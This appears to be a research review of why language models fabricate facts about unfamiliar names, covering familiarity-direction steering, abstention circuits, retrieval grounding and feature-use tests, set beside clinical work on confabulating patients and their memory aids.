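To steer the chat version of Gemma 2, Ferrando and colleagues added the chosen feature's direction d, scaled by α, to the residual stream (x_new = x + αd). They did this at the last token of the name and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's message. They set α between 400 and 550, which made the added vector about twice as long as the residual stream vector.

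Without steering, the smaller model abstained on some of 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-entity direction made it abstain on nearly all of them, for every type of name, and also on a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction could make the model invent facts, as it did for Wilson Brown, but lowered the overall abstention rate only slightly. Removing the unknown-entity direction from the weights, so that no layer could write along it, lowered the rate much more.

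The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The measured effect also depends on how researchers count abstentions. When *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) repeated the steering at a strength of 400 with stricter scoring, abstentions rose from 132 to 316 out of 400, a large effect but well short of total.

Strength also matters. Ferrando and colleagues asked a small Gemma chat model where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, and added the unknown-entity direction at increasing strengths:

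| Strength | Response |
|---|---|
| 0 | Berlin, Germany |
| 100 | Germany |
| 200 and 300 | Declines, citing a lack of access to real-time information |
| 400 | Reports finding no information about him |
| 500 | Describes him as a professional soccer player |
| 600 | Declines |
| 700 | Asks for the correct spelling of his name |
| 800 to 1,000 | Calls him Leo Barnhart, a professional soccer player |

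Weak steering left a specific answer in place, and very strong steering produced a new claim, which was false because the players in the data set were basketball players. This result comes from only one question, but it suggests that developers cannot simply increase the steering strength until fabrication stops.

Steering also affects how the model retrieves facts. The attention heads that carry facts from a name to the answer normally attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention even to known names, and adding the known-entity direction increased it. Adding the unknown-entity direction therefore interferes with retrieving facts the model has, as well as making it say "I don't know", so misdirected steering could damage an answer even if the model still gives one.

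### Declining by default in Claude

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a circuit through which familiarity might control abstention in an unsteered model. Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default, and it answers only when features for known entities inhibit that default.

In the main example, a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays. The question itself activates a group of "can't answer" features, and the unfamiliar name strengthens them. Nothing inhibits these features, so the model apologises and declines to answer. When the user asks about Michael Jordan instead, known-entity features suppress the "can't answer" features and the model replies "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features during the Batkin question, the model claimed that he played chess.

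The same failure can happen without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. His name had activated some of the known-entity features, though more weakly than Michael Jordan's. That was apparently enough to suppress the default, even though the model could not readily recall the title of one of his papers. Strongly inhibiting those features made the "can't answer" features more active, and the model eventually declined. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

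This is the strongest evidence for treating the familiarity signal itself. As in the butcher-on-the-bus phenomenon, Karpathy's name was familiar to the model, but the model lacked the particular fact that the question called for. It fabricated while the signal was high and stopped when the researchers lowered it.

The account is incomplete, however. The researchers traced only a few short prompts, and Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the computation. The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity. Activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan.

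Other models may not decline by default. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights and found nearly the opposite order. Parts of the network that promote answering push the model towards an answer in the earlier layers, and parts that promote abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse this. Even when a model eventually abstained correctly, it kept moving towards an answer through about the first 80% of the layers.

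Both accounts may be right, because the models and questions differ. Many of Nguyen and colleagues' questions came with a passage that lacked the answer, so recognising a name would not have been enough to decide whether to reply. But the accounts imply different treatments. If declining is the default, it should be enough to stop familiarity from suppressing it, whereas if abstention is a weak, late correction, the correction itself may need strengthening.

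### A dose-response curve in Gemma 4

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) has the clearest measurements of how abstention changes with steering strength. Brzezinka asked Gemma-4-12B, a newer Google model, short questions in Polish about 42 well-known athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones.

Brzezinka did not use an SAE. The familiarity direction was the model's average activation for well-known athletes minus its average for the other two groups, measured at layer 30 and scaled to a length of 1. While the model generated its answer, the experiment added this direction at every token:

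x_new = x + α × (‖x‖/√3840) × d.

Here ‖x‖ is the length of the activation vector and 3840 is the number of values in it. Since √3840 is about 62, a strength of 8 adds a vector about 13% as long as the original, and a strength of 24 adds one about 39% as long. These additions are much smaller than the ones Ferrando and colleagues used, but they applied to every token instead of a few.

Without steering, Gemma-4-12B abstained on 24% of the well-known athletes. This rate rose steadily to 100% as the push towards "unfamiliar" reached a strength of 24. Abstention on the obscure and invented athletes together started at 73% and fell to 0% once the push towards "familiar" reached a strength of 8. The model then fluently invented biographies for them. The starting rates are imprecise because each group had only 42 athletes (the 95% confidence interval for the 24% figure is 14% to 39%), but sampling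 error cannot explain changes this large.

Random directions of the same length never made the model decline in Polish. At the strengths where familiarity steering had its full effect, they produced signs of corruption in every response. None of the responses steered by familiarity showed such signs. Arbitrary disturbance of the network therefore does not explain the result, though other meaningful directions might also change whether the model declines.

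Brzezinka also found a separate, later direction for declining to answer, at layer 44. Steering against it cut abstention on the unfamiliar athletes from 73% to 36%. Steering towards it left abstention on the well-known athletes unchanged, as a remedy should, but raised abstention on the unfamiliar ones by only 5 to 7 percentage points, too little to prevent much fabrication. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' picture of a late correction with limited power.

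The experiment covered one model and one kind of person, and Brzezinka calculated the direction from the same athletes used to test it. A check that left some athletes out of the calculation suggests that this had little effect on the direction itself. A greater limitation is that Brzezinka applied the push throughout the answer, which shows how strongly the direction can affect the model but not how much the model relies on it when reading a question.

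### Familiarity as a matter of degree

If familiarity varies by degree, developers might be able to choose a steering strength that affects obscure names but not better-known ones. To test whether familiarity varies this way, Brzezinka collected the names of 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, grouped them into ten bands of popularity by Wikipedia page views, and added 240 invented names. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, gave each name a familiarity score.

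The probe distinguished real names from invented ones in all four model families, but its score followed popularity much more closely in some than in others. The average rank correlation between score and popularity, where 1 would be a perfect match, was 0.57 in Bielik-11B, a model built for Polish, and 0.28 in PLLuM-12B, an existing model further trained on Polish text. It was only 0.11 in Qwen3-14B and 0.09 in Gemma-4-12B. The model that PLLuM-12B started from had a correlation of 0.10, so the training on Polish text probably produced most of PLLuM-12B's correlation.

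Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 had the most graded familiarity signals, but they never declined in 1,600 answers each. Gemma-4-12B did decline, but its signal for these Polish names was closer to all-or-nothing than graded. Nobody has tested whether familiarity steering can make the other families start abstaining.

### Divided attention in confabulating patients

Clinicians cannot add a chosen direction to a patient's brain activity. The nearest equivalent is to interfere with the patient's processing of irrelevant information, which, according to Ciaramelli, inflates the feeling of rightness. She and her colleagues predicted that patients would make fewer false claims if they had less attention available for irrelevant information.

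Ciaramelli, Ghetti and Borsotti (2009), in *Divided attention during retrieval suppresses false recognition in confabulation*, gave recognition tests to confabulating patients, healthy people, and patients who did not confabulate but had similar problems with memory and planning. Participants took the tests with either full or divided attention. In the first experiment, dividing attention reduced false recognition in the confabulating patients but increased it in the other two groups.

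The second experiment used lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "tired". People who study such a list often claim to have seen a word that fits its theme but was not on it, such as "sleep". Divided attention reduced the confabulating patients' false recognition of unrelated words but did not change their false recognition of these theme words. In the other groups, both kinds of error increased. Ciaramelli and colleagues had found in 2006 that confabulating patients could not reduce their false recognition of unrelated words under conditions that helped other amnesic patients do so. Distraction therefore seems to have reduced errors that confabulating patients could not reduce deliberately.

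Like steering, divided attention acts while a person retrieves an answer and does not rely on advice or training. It also seems to have done more than make patients say "no" more often, since general caution should have reduced claims about the theme words too. That evidence is not conclusive, because distraction raised those claims in everyone else, and a similar increase in the confabulating patients could have hidden the effect of greater caution.

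The comparison is limited because divided attention takes away a resource that many mental processes share, whereas steering changes a chosen direction by a chosen amount. The study also did not measure the feeling of rightness in the brain or show that it had fallen. The patients were judging words on a list, so the result does not establish that distraction would stop someone from leaving hospital for a job he no longer has.

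It is also hard to reconcile with the Granada trial, in which the therapist told patients to pay more attention and think before answering. The difference may come from how patients used their attention. The Granada patients practised looking for evidence of where an item came from, while Ciaramelli and colleagues think their patients were dwelling on irrelevant associations. No study has compared the two approaches in the same patients.

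The opposite effects in the comparison groups are a reason for engineers to be careful, because an intervention that helps when the familiarity signal is too high can do harm when the signal is working normally. Both situations can arise in a language model within a minute, depending on whom the user asks about.

### Why a constant push costs correct answers

Nguyen and colleagues measure whether a model is about to answer or abstain. Just before the model begins its reply, they take the score of the most likely token that would start an answer and subtract the score of the most likely token that would start an abstention. A positive margin means the model is about to answer. The sign of this margin matched what the models did in 97.6% of cases on average.

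Suppose steering lowers the margin by the same amount for every question. The figures below are hypothetical.

| Question about | Margin before | After a push of 3 | After a push of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A famous player, fact known | +6 | +3, correct | +1, correct |
| A minor player, fact known | +2 | −1, abstains | −3, abstains |
| A familiar player, fact not known | +4 | +1, fabricates | −1, abstains |
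| An invented player | +1 | −2, abstains | −4, abstains |

A constant push moves the point at which the model stops answering but leaves the questions in the same order of familiarity. As with Karpathy, the familiar player with the missing fact starts with a higher signal than the minor player whose details the model has learned, so any constant push strong enough to stop that fabrication also stops a correct answer. In a real network, later layers would change the margins by unequal amounts, but the difficulty remains because the push is the same whether or not the model has learned the fact.

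Real models show the same trade-off. When Nguyen and colleagues amplified the model parts that favour abstaining by up to three times, the rate of answering unanswerable questions fell from 29.6% to 19.7%. But the rate of wrongly abstaining on answerable questions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%, almost cancelling the gain. Amplifying the parts that favour answering had the reverse effect.

The side effects can be much larger. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) steered Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to recognise mathematics problems that had no solution. At high steering strengths, it abstained on about 60% to 80% of solvable problems, up from 1%.

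### Steering only when knowledge is missing

Conditional steering adds a gate, g, that controls when the push applies:

x_new = x + α × g(x) × d.

Fixing g at 1 gives ordinary steering, and setting it to 0 leaves the model unchanged. Xiros and colleagues set g to 1 only at tokens where a probe gave a probability above 0.5 that the problem was unsolvable. In the Qwen3 models, this brought abstention on solvable problems back down to a low level while still making the models abstain on more of the unsolvable ones. In the Gemma and Llama models they tried, steering shifted internal activity but had no effect on abstention, with or without the gate.

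The benefit depends on how accurate the gate is. Take a model that gives 40 correct answers, 40 fabrications and 20 abstentions, and suppose the push makes it abstain whenever the gate opens. If the gate opens for 80% of the fabrications and 10% of the correct answers, the model will give 36 correct answers, 8 fabrications and 56 abstentions. Without a gate, the same push would make it abstain all 100 times.

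A gate this good may make steering unnecessary, because a program could read the gate and return "I don't know" itself, or send the question to a search tool. Nguyen and colleagues tested a version of this in which a small classifier reads the parts of the network involved in the decision and chooses whether to abstain. Without any steering, wrong abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%, and the share of correct decisions rose by 12.2 percentage points. Steering might still be useful for a long answer in which the model has only some of the facts, because a gate that works token by token could leave the well-supported parts unchanged, but these experiments did not test that.

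The gate's input matters just as much. A gate that responds only to the familiarity of a name would stay shut for Karpathy, because his name is familiar. It needs to respond to whether the model has the particular fact. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that comes closer to this, active just before the answer and associated with text about undisclosed or uncertain information. It separated questions the model would get wrong from ones it would get right with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A gate based on this feature would be useful, but it would still miss many fabrications and block many correct answers.

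Developers can also build the condition into the weights. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) calculates one steering direction that encourages abstention on questions the model cannot answer and another that reinforces correct answers on questions it can. It adds the appropriate direction to each activation and trains the model to produce the result by itself. The method reads the last token of the question instead of the name, so it should be better suited to questions about familiar people when the model lacks the requested fact. *Dr. No* (2026) applies a related idea to models that answer questions about images. It uses SAE features associated with abstaining and answering to make the model refuse unsupported questions while preserving correct answers to the rest.

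A developer would probably have to repeat at least some of this work for each new model. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) transferred probes and steering directions between three models. The probes kept 89% to 96% of their advantage over chance, but the transferred directions increased abstention on uncertain errors by only 30% to 79% as much as the receiving model's own direction did. A probe used as a gate may therefore work fairly well in another model, while the steering it controls becomes much less effective.

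## Supplying outside evidence through memory aids and retrieval

The treated patients in Granada confabulated less, but after a long delay they still recalled only about two words from a list of 16. They needed another way to know what day it was or whether they had an appointment. On one view of rehabilitation, therapists should supplement a memory this poor with an outside record instead of trying to repair it. Retrieval applies the same idea to language models by giving them documents to answer from.

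An outside record helps only if someone consults it and it contains the answer. Confabulating patients often have trouble consulting the record. Language models have more trouble when the record lacks the answer, because they tend to answer anyway.

### Diaries, boards, photographs and supervision

Gopi and colleagues divide external aids into changes to a patient's surroundings and devices that store information. Changes to the surroundings include labels on doors, arrows that show the way, and objects left where the patient will need them. Storage devices include notebooks, calendars and phones. A patient has to remember to open a notebook, whereas a label works as soon as the patient sees it.

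Patients may need training to use a memory notebook. Gopi and colleagues describe a three-phase method that a 19-year-old with severe memory problems followed over six months. The patient learned what each section of the notebook was for, practised writing in it, and then used it in everyday settings.

Orientation boards display facts such as the date. In *Cognitive rehabilitation for reversible and progressive brain injury*, a therapist gave a man with severe memory loss a large chart of the day, date, month and year, and he had to report these to his carer three times a day. His sense of the date remained poor, so the therapist later gave him an orientation card. He seems not to have used it, possibly because his carer asked him about the chart but he had to remember the card himself.

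Photographs can record events that a patient never wrote down. *Lifelog Retrieval From Daily Digital Data* describes a patient with amnesia whose wearable camera, a SenseCam, improved recall in both the short and the long term, while a written diary helped only in the short term. Diaries also depend on the writer's memory. *Cognitive Intervention Targeting Autobiographical Memory Impairment in Patients With Schizophrenia* warns that therapists cannot verify diary entries, so patients may rehearse false memories. The danger is greater for people who confabulate, since they can write their false memories in the diary.

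Supervision replaces the patient's judgement with someone else's. Triviño and colleagues report that before treatment their patients needed supervision to stop them leaving, and those paralysed on one side needed physical restraints so they would not fall when they tried to walk. This kept patients safe without changing what they believed. Supervision may also have to continue indefinitely. *Rehabilitation in severe memory deficit* (Sousa, 2017) describes a patient with amnesia whose recall improved with repetition but who still needed constant monitoring.

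Much of this evidence comes from people with memory loss who were not selected for confabulation. In the confabulation cases described earlier, therapists used diaries, photographs and letters mainly to confront patients with their errors, so it is hard to separate the records' effect from the therapist's. Research on Korsakoff's syndrome, in which confabulation is common, was also limited in 2015, when *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome* called knowledge of how to apply such techniques "still in its infancy".

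### Why a patient may not consult a record

People usually look something up because they are unsure of it. Schnider describes a retired psychiatrist who was certain that patients were waiting for him, and so had no reason to check a calendar. Triviño and colleagues report that patients unaware of their deficits consider a diary useless. *Prevalences and Indications of Psychotropic Drug Prescriptions in Nursing Home Residents* notes that poor awareness can also lead people with Korsakoff's syndrome to reject care.

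Some patients may have trouble using written memory aids. There is no evidence that Henry Molaison, the amnesic patient known as H.M., kept a diary or other reminders. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia II* suggests that he may have found diary entries difficult to write and later to understand.

Patients can also explain away the evidence. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* describes a 77-year-old woman, A.R., who talked about journeys she had never made. When doctors asked why there were no photographs, she gave plausible reasons. Her stories tended to begin when she saw pictures of cities around the world. The pictures were genuine but showed nothing about her life, and they seem to have prompted false memories instead of correcting them.

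Patients who don't doubt their memories could consult the record at fixed times instead of waiting until they feel unsure. People with Korsakoff's syndrome can learn new procedures, so some might learn to check a board every morning. If they can't, a carer has to bring the record to them.

### How retrieval grounding works

Basic retrieval grounding resembles the carer more than the diary, because a program looks up every question, however confident the model is. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, built such a system from a wiki about the video game Minecraft. It works as follows:

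1. The program splits the wiki's 2,642 pages into 11,612 passages of about 1,500 characters each.
2. A separate model converts each passage into an embedding, a vector that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. When a question arrives, the program ranks the passages twice: once by the words they share with the question, and once by how similar their embeddings are to the question's.
4. It merges the two rankings and keeps the top five passages.
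5. It adds these passages to the model's input along with the question, and the model writes an answer.

The merged score of a passage is

1/(k + r₁) + 1/(k + r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are its two ranks and k is a constant, often 60. A passage that comes third in both rankings scores 0.0317, which narrowly beats the 0.0307 of one that comes first and tenth.

These steps rank passages by how closely they relate to the question. They don't check whether the passages contain the answer, so some passages will always come top, even when none contains it. When the wiki did contain the answer, the right passage was among the five retrieved 91% of the time.

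### How far retrieval reduces fabrication

Thakur and colleagues asked 1,000 questions. The program searched a copy of the wiki from 31 March 2025, which contained the answers to 700 of them. The other 300 were about features added to the wiki after that date. An audit found no evidence that the models had learned about these features in training. The table gives averages for 27 models, 13 of which were tested both with and without step-by-step thinking.

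| | No retrieval | One search | Up to three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answerable questions** | | | |
| Accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |
| **Unanswerable questions** | | | |
| Abstained | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Denied that the thing exists | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Gave some other answer | about 50% | about 30% | about 36% |

The accuracy score gives half marks for partly correct answers. The last row is the remainder after the two above it. A single search nearly tripled accuracy and made invented answers to unanswerable questions about two fifths less frequent.

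One of the unanswerable questions was how many armour points copper horse armour provides; the correct answer is four. Llama 3.3 70B answered eight without retrieval and abstained with it. Qwen3 32B, given passages that listed leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour, answered zero on the grounds that copper horse armour did not exist. Thakur and colleagues do not count such denials as abstentions, because an item missing from an old wiki may still exist in the current game.

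The effect of retrieval on correct abstention varied widely between models. It raised Gemma 4 31B's rate from 6% to 83%, but Qwen3-Next 80B's only from 9% to 13%, although Qwen3-Next was slightly more accurate on the answerable questions. Among the open models, larger ones were more accurate but no better at abstaining. The test did not include the strongest closed models of 2026.

Wrong answers fell less in other tests. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, before any abstention training, documents cut Qwen2.5 7B's wrong answers by about a quarter but did not reduce Llama 3.1 8B's. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested Mistral 3 7B on questions that require combining several facts. Documents raised its correct answers from 6.6% to 28.8%, but wrong answers fell only from 63.6% to 59.4%. Most of the gain came from a fall in abstentions, from 29.8% to 11.8%. Retrieval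 therefore adds correct answers more effectively than it removes wrong ones.

### When the documents do not contain the answer

Joren and colleagues call a set of documents sufficient if a reader could draw a plausible, definite answer from it, even a false one. Suppose the question is which country Ali lives in. A document that says only that he lives in Paris is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

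They labelled 115 difficult questions by hand and found that 63 had sufficient documents and 52 did not. Their published percentages convert to these counts:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sufficient documents (63 questions)** | | | |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 53 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 52 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54 | 2 | 7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49 | 11 | 3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 45 | 16 | 2 |
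| **Insufficient documents (52 questions)** | | | |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 21 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 8 | 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 19 | 28 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4 | 10 | 38 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 5 | 18 | 29 |

With insufficient documents, the models abstained more than half the time. When they answered, they were wrong 71% of the time, compared with 15% when the documents were sufficient. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made two errors with sufficient documents and 19 with insufficient ones. These are 2024 models, but the 2026 Minecraft results show that the problem persists in many newer ones.

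Making models abstain whenever the documents are insufficient would also discard correct answers. On three larger sets of questions, the leading models were right 35% to 62% of the time in such cases. Sometimes they could answer without the documents, and sometimes the documents supplied the one missing piece. Joren and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier to combine a sufficiency label with the model's stated confidence. When the models did answer, this raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10%.

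Joren and colleagues also found that documents made models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstentions fell from 84% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 19%. Thakur and colleagues found the opposite on their unanswerable questions, but the two results are compatible. Every question in Joren and colleagues' study had an answer, so when the models abstained less, some of their additional answers were correct. Those two models also abstained on most questions without documents, whereas most models in the Minecraft test rarely did.

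In the Minecraft test, letting models search again when they judged the passages insufficient made matters worse. With up to two more searches allowed, accuracy rose by less than one percentage point and correct abstentions fell by ten. GPT-OSS 120B, for example, abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube after one search, but after searching further it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes. Retrieving ten passages at once instead of five also reduced correct abstentions, from 57% to 52% in 11 models, so the amount of related text may be part of the problem. Like A.R. with her pictures of cities, the models were more prone to error when they had material on the right subject that did not answer the question.

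The wording of the instructions matters a great deal. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) asked three-part questions and usually supplied material for only one or two parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. When Mohammadi added a sentence telling the models to answer only from the material and to say when it did not cover something, the rates fell to 0% and 6%, although Llama now withheld 7% of the answers that the material supported.

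This was a pilot with 30 cases, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded its own answers as well as Llama's. The remaining errors were mostly overstatements. For example, material saying that many job sites prohibit bots led to an unqualified "no". Even with the extra instruction, a stronger grader found unsupported additions in 17% of Claude's answers to covered parts and 19% of Llama's.

Restricting a model to its documents is a disadvantage when its own knowledge would help. Thakur and colleagues found that such a prompt made models decline many of the answerable Minecraft questions. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) also found that some models abstained even though the documents were sufficient, while many filled gaps with plausible but unsupported content.

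### Using familiarity to decide when to look something up

Looking up every question wastes effort on facts the model already knows. A program could use a familiarity score to limit retrieval to questions about unfamiliar names. It would pass the question through the model once and read the score at the question's last token, before the model starts answering. If the score were below a chosen threshold, the program would fetch documents first. Otherwise, the model would answer from memory.

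Brzezinka tested whether a probe could make this decision. For each of four models, a probe trained on other names scored the names of 240 real Polish people and cities and 80 invented ones. The results are areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen real name gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen invented one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

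Brzezinka also had each model answer a question about each real name five times and used another model to grade the answers. The last column shows how well low familiarity identified the names that a model mostly got wrong.

| | Real or invented name | Wrong or correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| PLLuM-12B | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.86 | 0.91 |

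The probe separated real names from invented ones well in every model. A classifier given only the spelling of the names reached 0.79, so part of the probe's success may come from how the invented names are spelled.

The figures for wrong answers are less consistent and harder to interpret. Gemma's score is below chance largely because the grader counted most of its abstentions as correct, and Gemma abstained mostly on unfamiliar names. Qwen3's 0.91 is based on only seven names that it mostly got right. Semantic entropy, a rival method, measures how much five answers to the same question differ in meaning. It scored between 0.76 and 0.81 on all four models, but it needs all five answers and another model call to compare them, so it cannot be used before the model answers to decide whether to retrieve documents.

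A program could instead wait for the model to abstain and then search, but three of the four models never abstained. Gemma abstained in 44% of its answers about real names and 62% of those about invented ones. However, it abstained in more than half of its answers about real people and only 3% of those about real cities, so its abstentions partly reflect caution about biographies. A probe that reads the model's familiarity signal can be useful even if the model does not act on that signal. Clinicians have no equivalent way to read a patient's feeling of rightness before he speaks, so they cannot use it to decide when to hand him his diary.

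Brzezinka proposes sending unfamiliar names to retrieval but did not test how many fabrications this would prevent. Abstaining on those names instead would leave many errors. The model, Bielik, was mostly wrong about 84% of the real names, and the error rate was still 70% when Brzezinka ranked the names by familiarity and averaged over every possible cut-off. Retrieved documents could help more than abstention here, because the model often lacks the facts even for names it recognises.

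For the same reason, familiarity alone is an imperfect trigger, and it would miss cases such as Karpathy's. Let c be the chance that the model answers correctly from memory and r the chance that it does so after a lookup. If a correct answer is worth 1 point and a lookup costs k points, looking up pays when

r − c > k.

If r is 0.8 and k is 0.1, the program should search whenever c is below 0.7. The program therefore needs an estimate of c, but Brzezinka's probe instead estimates whether a name is real. Its uncorrected scores were off by 41 to 64 percentage points on average as predictions of whether the model would answer correctly.

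### Delay, bad sources and missing documents

Retrieval delays the answer, because the model cannot start writing until the search has finished. It also takes more computation. Five passages in the Minecraft system add about 7,500 characters to the model's input, and repeated searches add more text and more decisions about whether to continue. Reading a probe takes little computation by comparison, but a question that triggers a search must go through the model again with the documents. Brzezinka counted passes through the model and did not measure time, so the experiment does not show how much delay a probe would save.

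A bad source can do more harm than a missing one. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested three small open models on questions such as who sang a particular song. Each question came once with five passages that lacked the answer, and once with four such passages and a misleading one, in which Setiawan had, for example, changed the correct name, Tami Lynn, to Anne Archer. When told to abstain if the information was insufficient, the models answered at most 1% of questions when the evidence was missing, but 42% when a passage was misleading. In 63% of those answers, they repeated the planted error. Telling them to reason about the evidence first reduced the answer rate only to 38%. Checking for sufficiency could not expose the misleading passage, because it appeared to contain enough information.

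Setiawan also had the models answer without documents, and made them abstain if this answer conflicted with their first one. With this check, they answered only 13% of the misleading questions, but withheld about half of the correct answers they had previously given from good documents. The check also fails when the model's memory contains the same error as the passage.

Some questions are not answered in any document. A carer may be unable to prove what a patient did last Tuesday if nobody recorded it, and a search program cannot find a minor player's birth date if no source gives it. The right response is then to abstain, but this risks over-refusal. In the Minecraft test, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking switched off had the highest rate of correct abstention, at 88%, but attempted only 79% of the questions the wiki could answer.

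## Whether models use the familiarity signal that steering changes

Steering along a familiarity direction can make a model abstain or fabricate, but this does not show that the model relies on that direction without steering. Steering can push a feature to values it never takes on ordinary questions, which may change the answer through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

The difference affects which remedies can work. If a model fabricates because its familiarity signal is too high for a name, lowering the signal to a value typical of unfamiliar names should stop it. Tests on the features that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2 suggest that such a small correction has very little effect. Results for other models and measures of familiarity are mixed.

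### Four claims about a feature

Che and Li, in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, distinguish four claims that researchers often run together. For the unknown-entity feature, they are:

- **Association:** the feature is more active on unknown names than on known ones.
- **Control:** changing the feature changes how often the model abstains.
- **Sufficiency:** giving the feature the value it normally has on an unknown name makes the model abstain as often as it would for an unknown name.
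- **Use:** the model's abstention depends on the feature, so taking away its normal value on unknown names makes the model abstain less.

Showing that a direction controls a behaviour is weak evidence that the model uses that direction, because many different directions can control the same behaviour. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues found in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) that steering more strongly made the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones, largely regardless of which direction they used.

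Knowledge abstention shows the same problem. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, calculated a direction in Qwen3-4B from 64 pairs of questions that differed only in a name, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote the invented novel *Starlight Reverie*. Adding the direction in the middle layers made the model abstain more, and subtracting it made it abstain less. They also calculated a direction from harmful and harmless requests, which had nothing to do with familiar names. The cosine between the two directions was only 0.19, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles.

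Subtracting the harmful-request direction nevertheless made the model fabricate. When asked who played Susie Trenton, an invented film character, the unsteered model did not recall her, but the steered model named a nonexistent actress. Itai and colleagues leave open what their directions represent.

### Testing a feature at its natural values

Che and Li test sufficiency and use with values that the feature takes on ordinary questions. They pair a question about a known name with the same type of question about an unknown one, and record the feature's value on each. They then run three tests:

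1. **Installation** asks about the known name with the feature set to its value on the unknown name. If the feature is sufficient, the model should now abstain as often as it does on unknown names.
2. **Removal** asks about the unknown name with the feature set to its value on the known name. If the model uses the feature, it should abstain less.
3. **Rescue** starts with an edit in an earlier layer that changes the feature and makes the model abstain less on unknown names. With that edit still in place, the researchers restore the feature in a later layer. Any abstention that returns must have depended on the feature.

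The first two scores are shares of the natural difference between the two kinds of question. Let K and U be the abstention rates on known and unknown names without any edit, I the rate on known names after installation, and M the rate on unknown names after removal. Then

installation = (I − K)/(U − K)

removal = (U − M)/(U − K).

If a model abstains on 30% of known names and 70% of unknown ones, and installation raises abstention on known names to 50%, the installation score is 0.5. The rescue score is the share of the lost abstention that comes back. On any of the tests, a score of 1 means a complete effect. Che and Li measure sufficiency by the installation score. They measure whether the model uses a feature by the larger of the removal and rescue scores, because either test alone can miss a feature that the model relies on.

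To check that the tests can give high scores, the researchers applied them to grammar. Earlier researchers had identified 147 features in Pythia-70M, a very small model, that help it choose "is" after "the nurse" and "are" after "the nurses". On nouns not used to identify the features, the set scored about 0.95 for installation, 0.95 for removal and 0.88 for rescue.

This is a fairly easy positive control. The set covers six layers, and the choice is between two verb forms. The familiarity tests instead edit one feature or direction at one token and measure a whole response.

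### The audit of the Gemma 2 features

The published features passed the tests of association and control. In separating known from unknown names, the known-entity feature had an AUROC of 0.87 and the unknown-entity feature 0.75, on a set of 800 names. Steering with the unknown-entity feature raised abstention from 33% to 79%, as described earlier.

That steering took the feature far outside its natural range. On a separate set of 400 questions about unknown names, its value was usually below 10 and never above 32, whereas the published steering pushed it to about 118. Che and Li set it to two different values at the last token of each name:

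| Value of the unknown-entity feature | Questions on which the model abstained |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 37.0% |
| 15.5, near the top of its natural range | 38.5% |
| 117.8, far beyond its natural range | 49.0% |

The natural value raised abstention by 1.5 percentage points (95% interval: −1.2 to 4.2). Even the extreme value raised it by only 12 points, compared with 46 for the published steering, which was also applied to the tokens after the name. So much of the published effect probably came from steering those later tokens.

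All of these questions were about unknown names, for which the feature may already have been having its effect. Che and Li avoided this problem by swapping values between known and unknown names in 148 pairs of questions, on which Gemma 2 abstained 30% of the time for known names and 58% for unknown ones. The table also includes their results for familiarity directions calculated without an SAE.

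| | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |
| Familiarity direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Familiarity direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Grammar features, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

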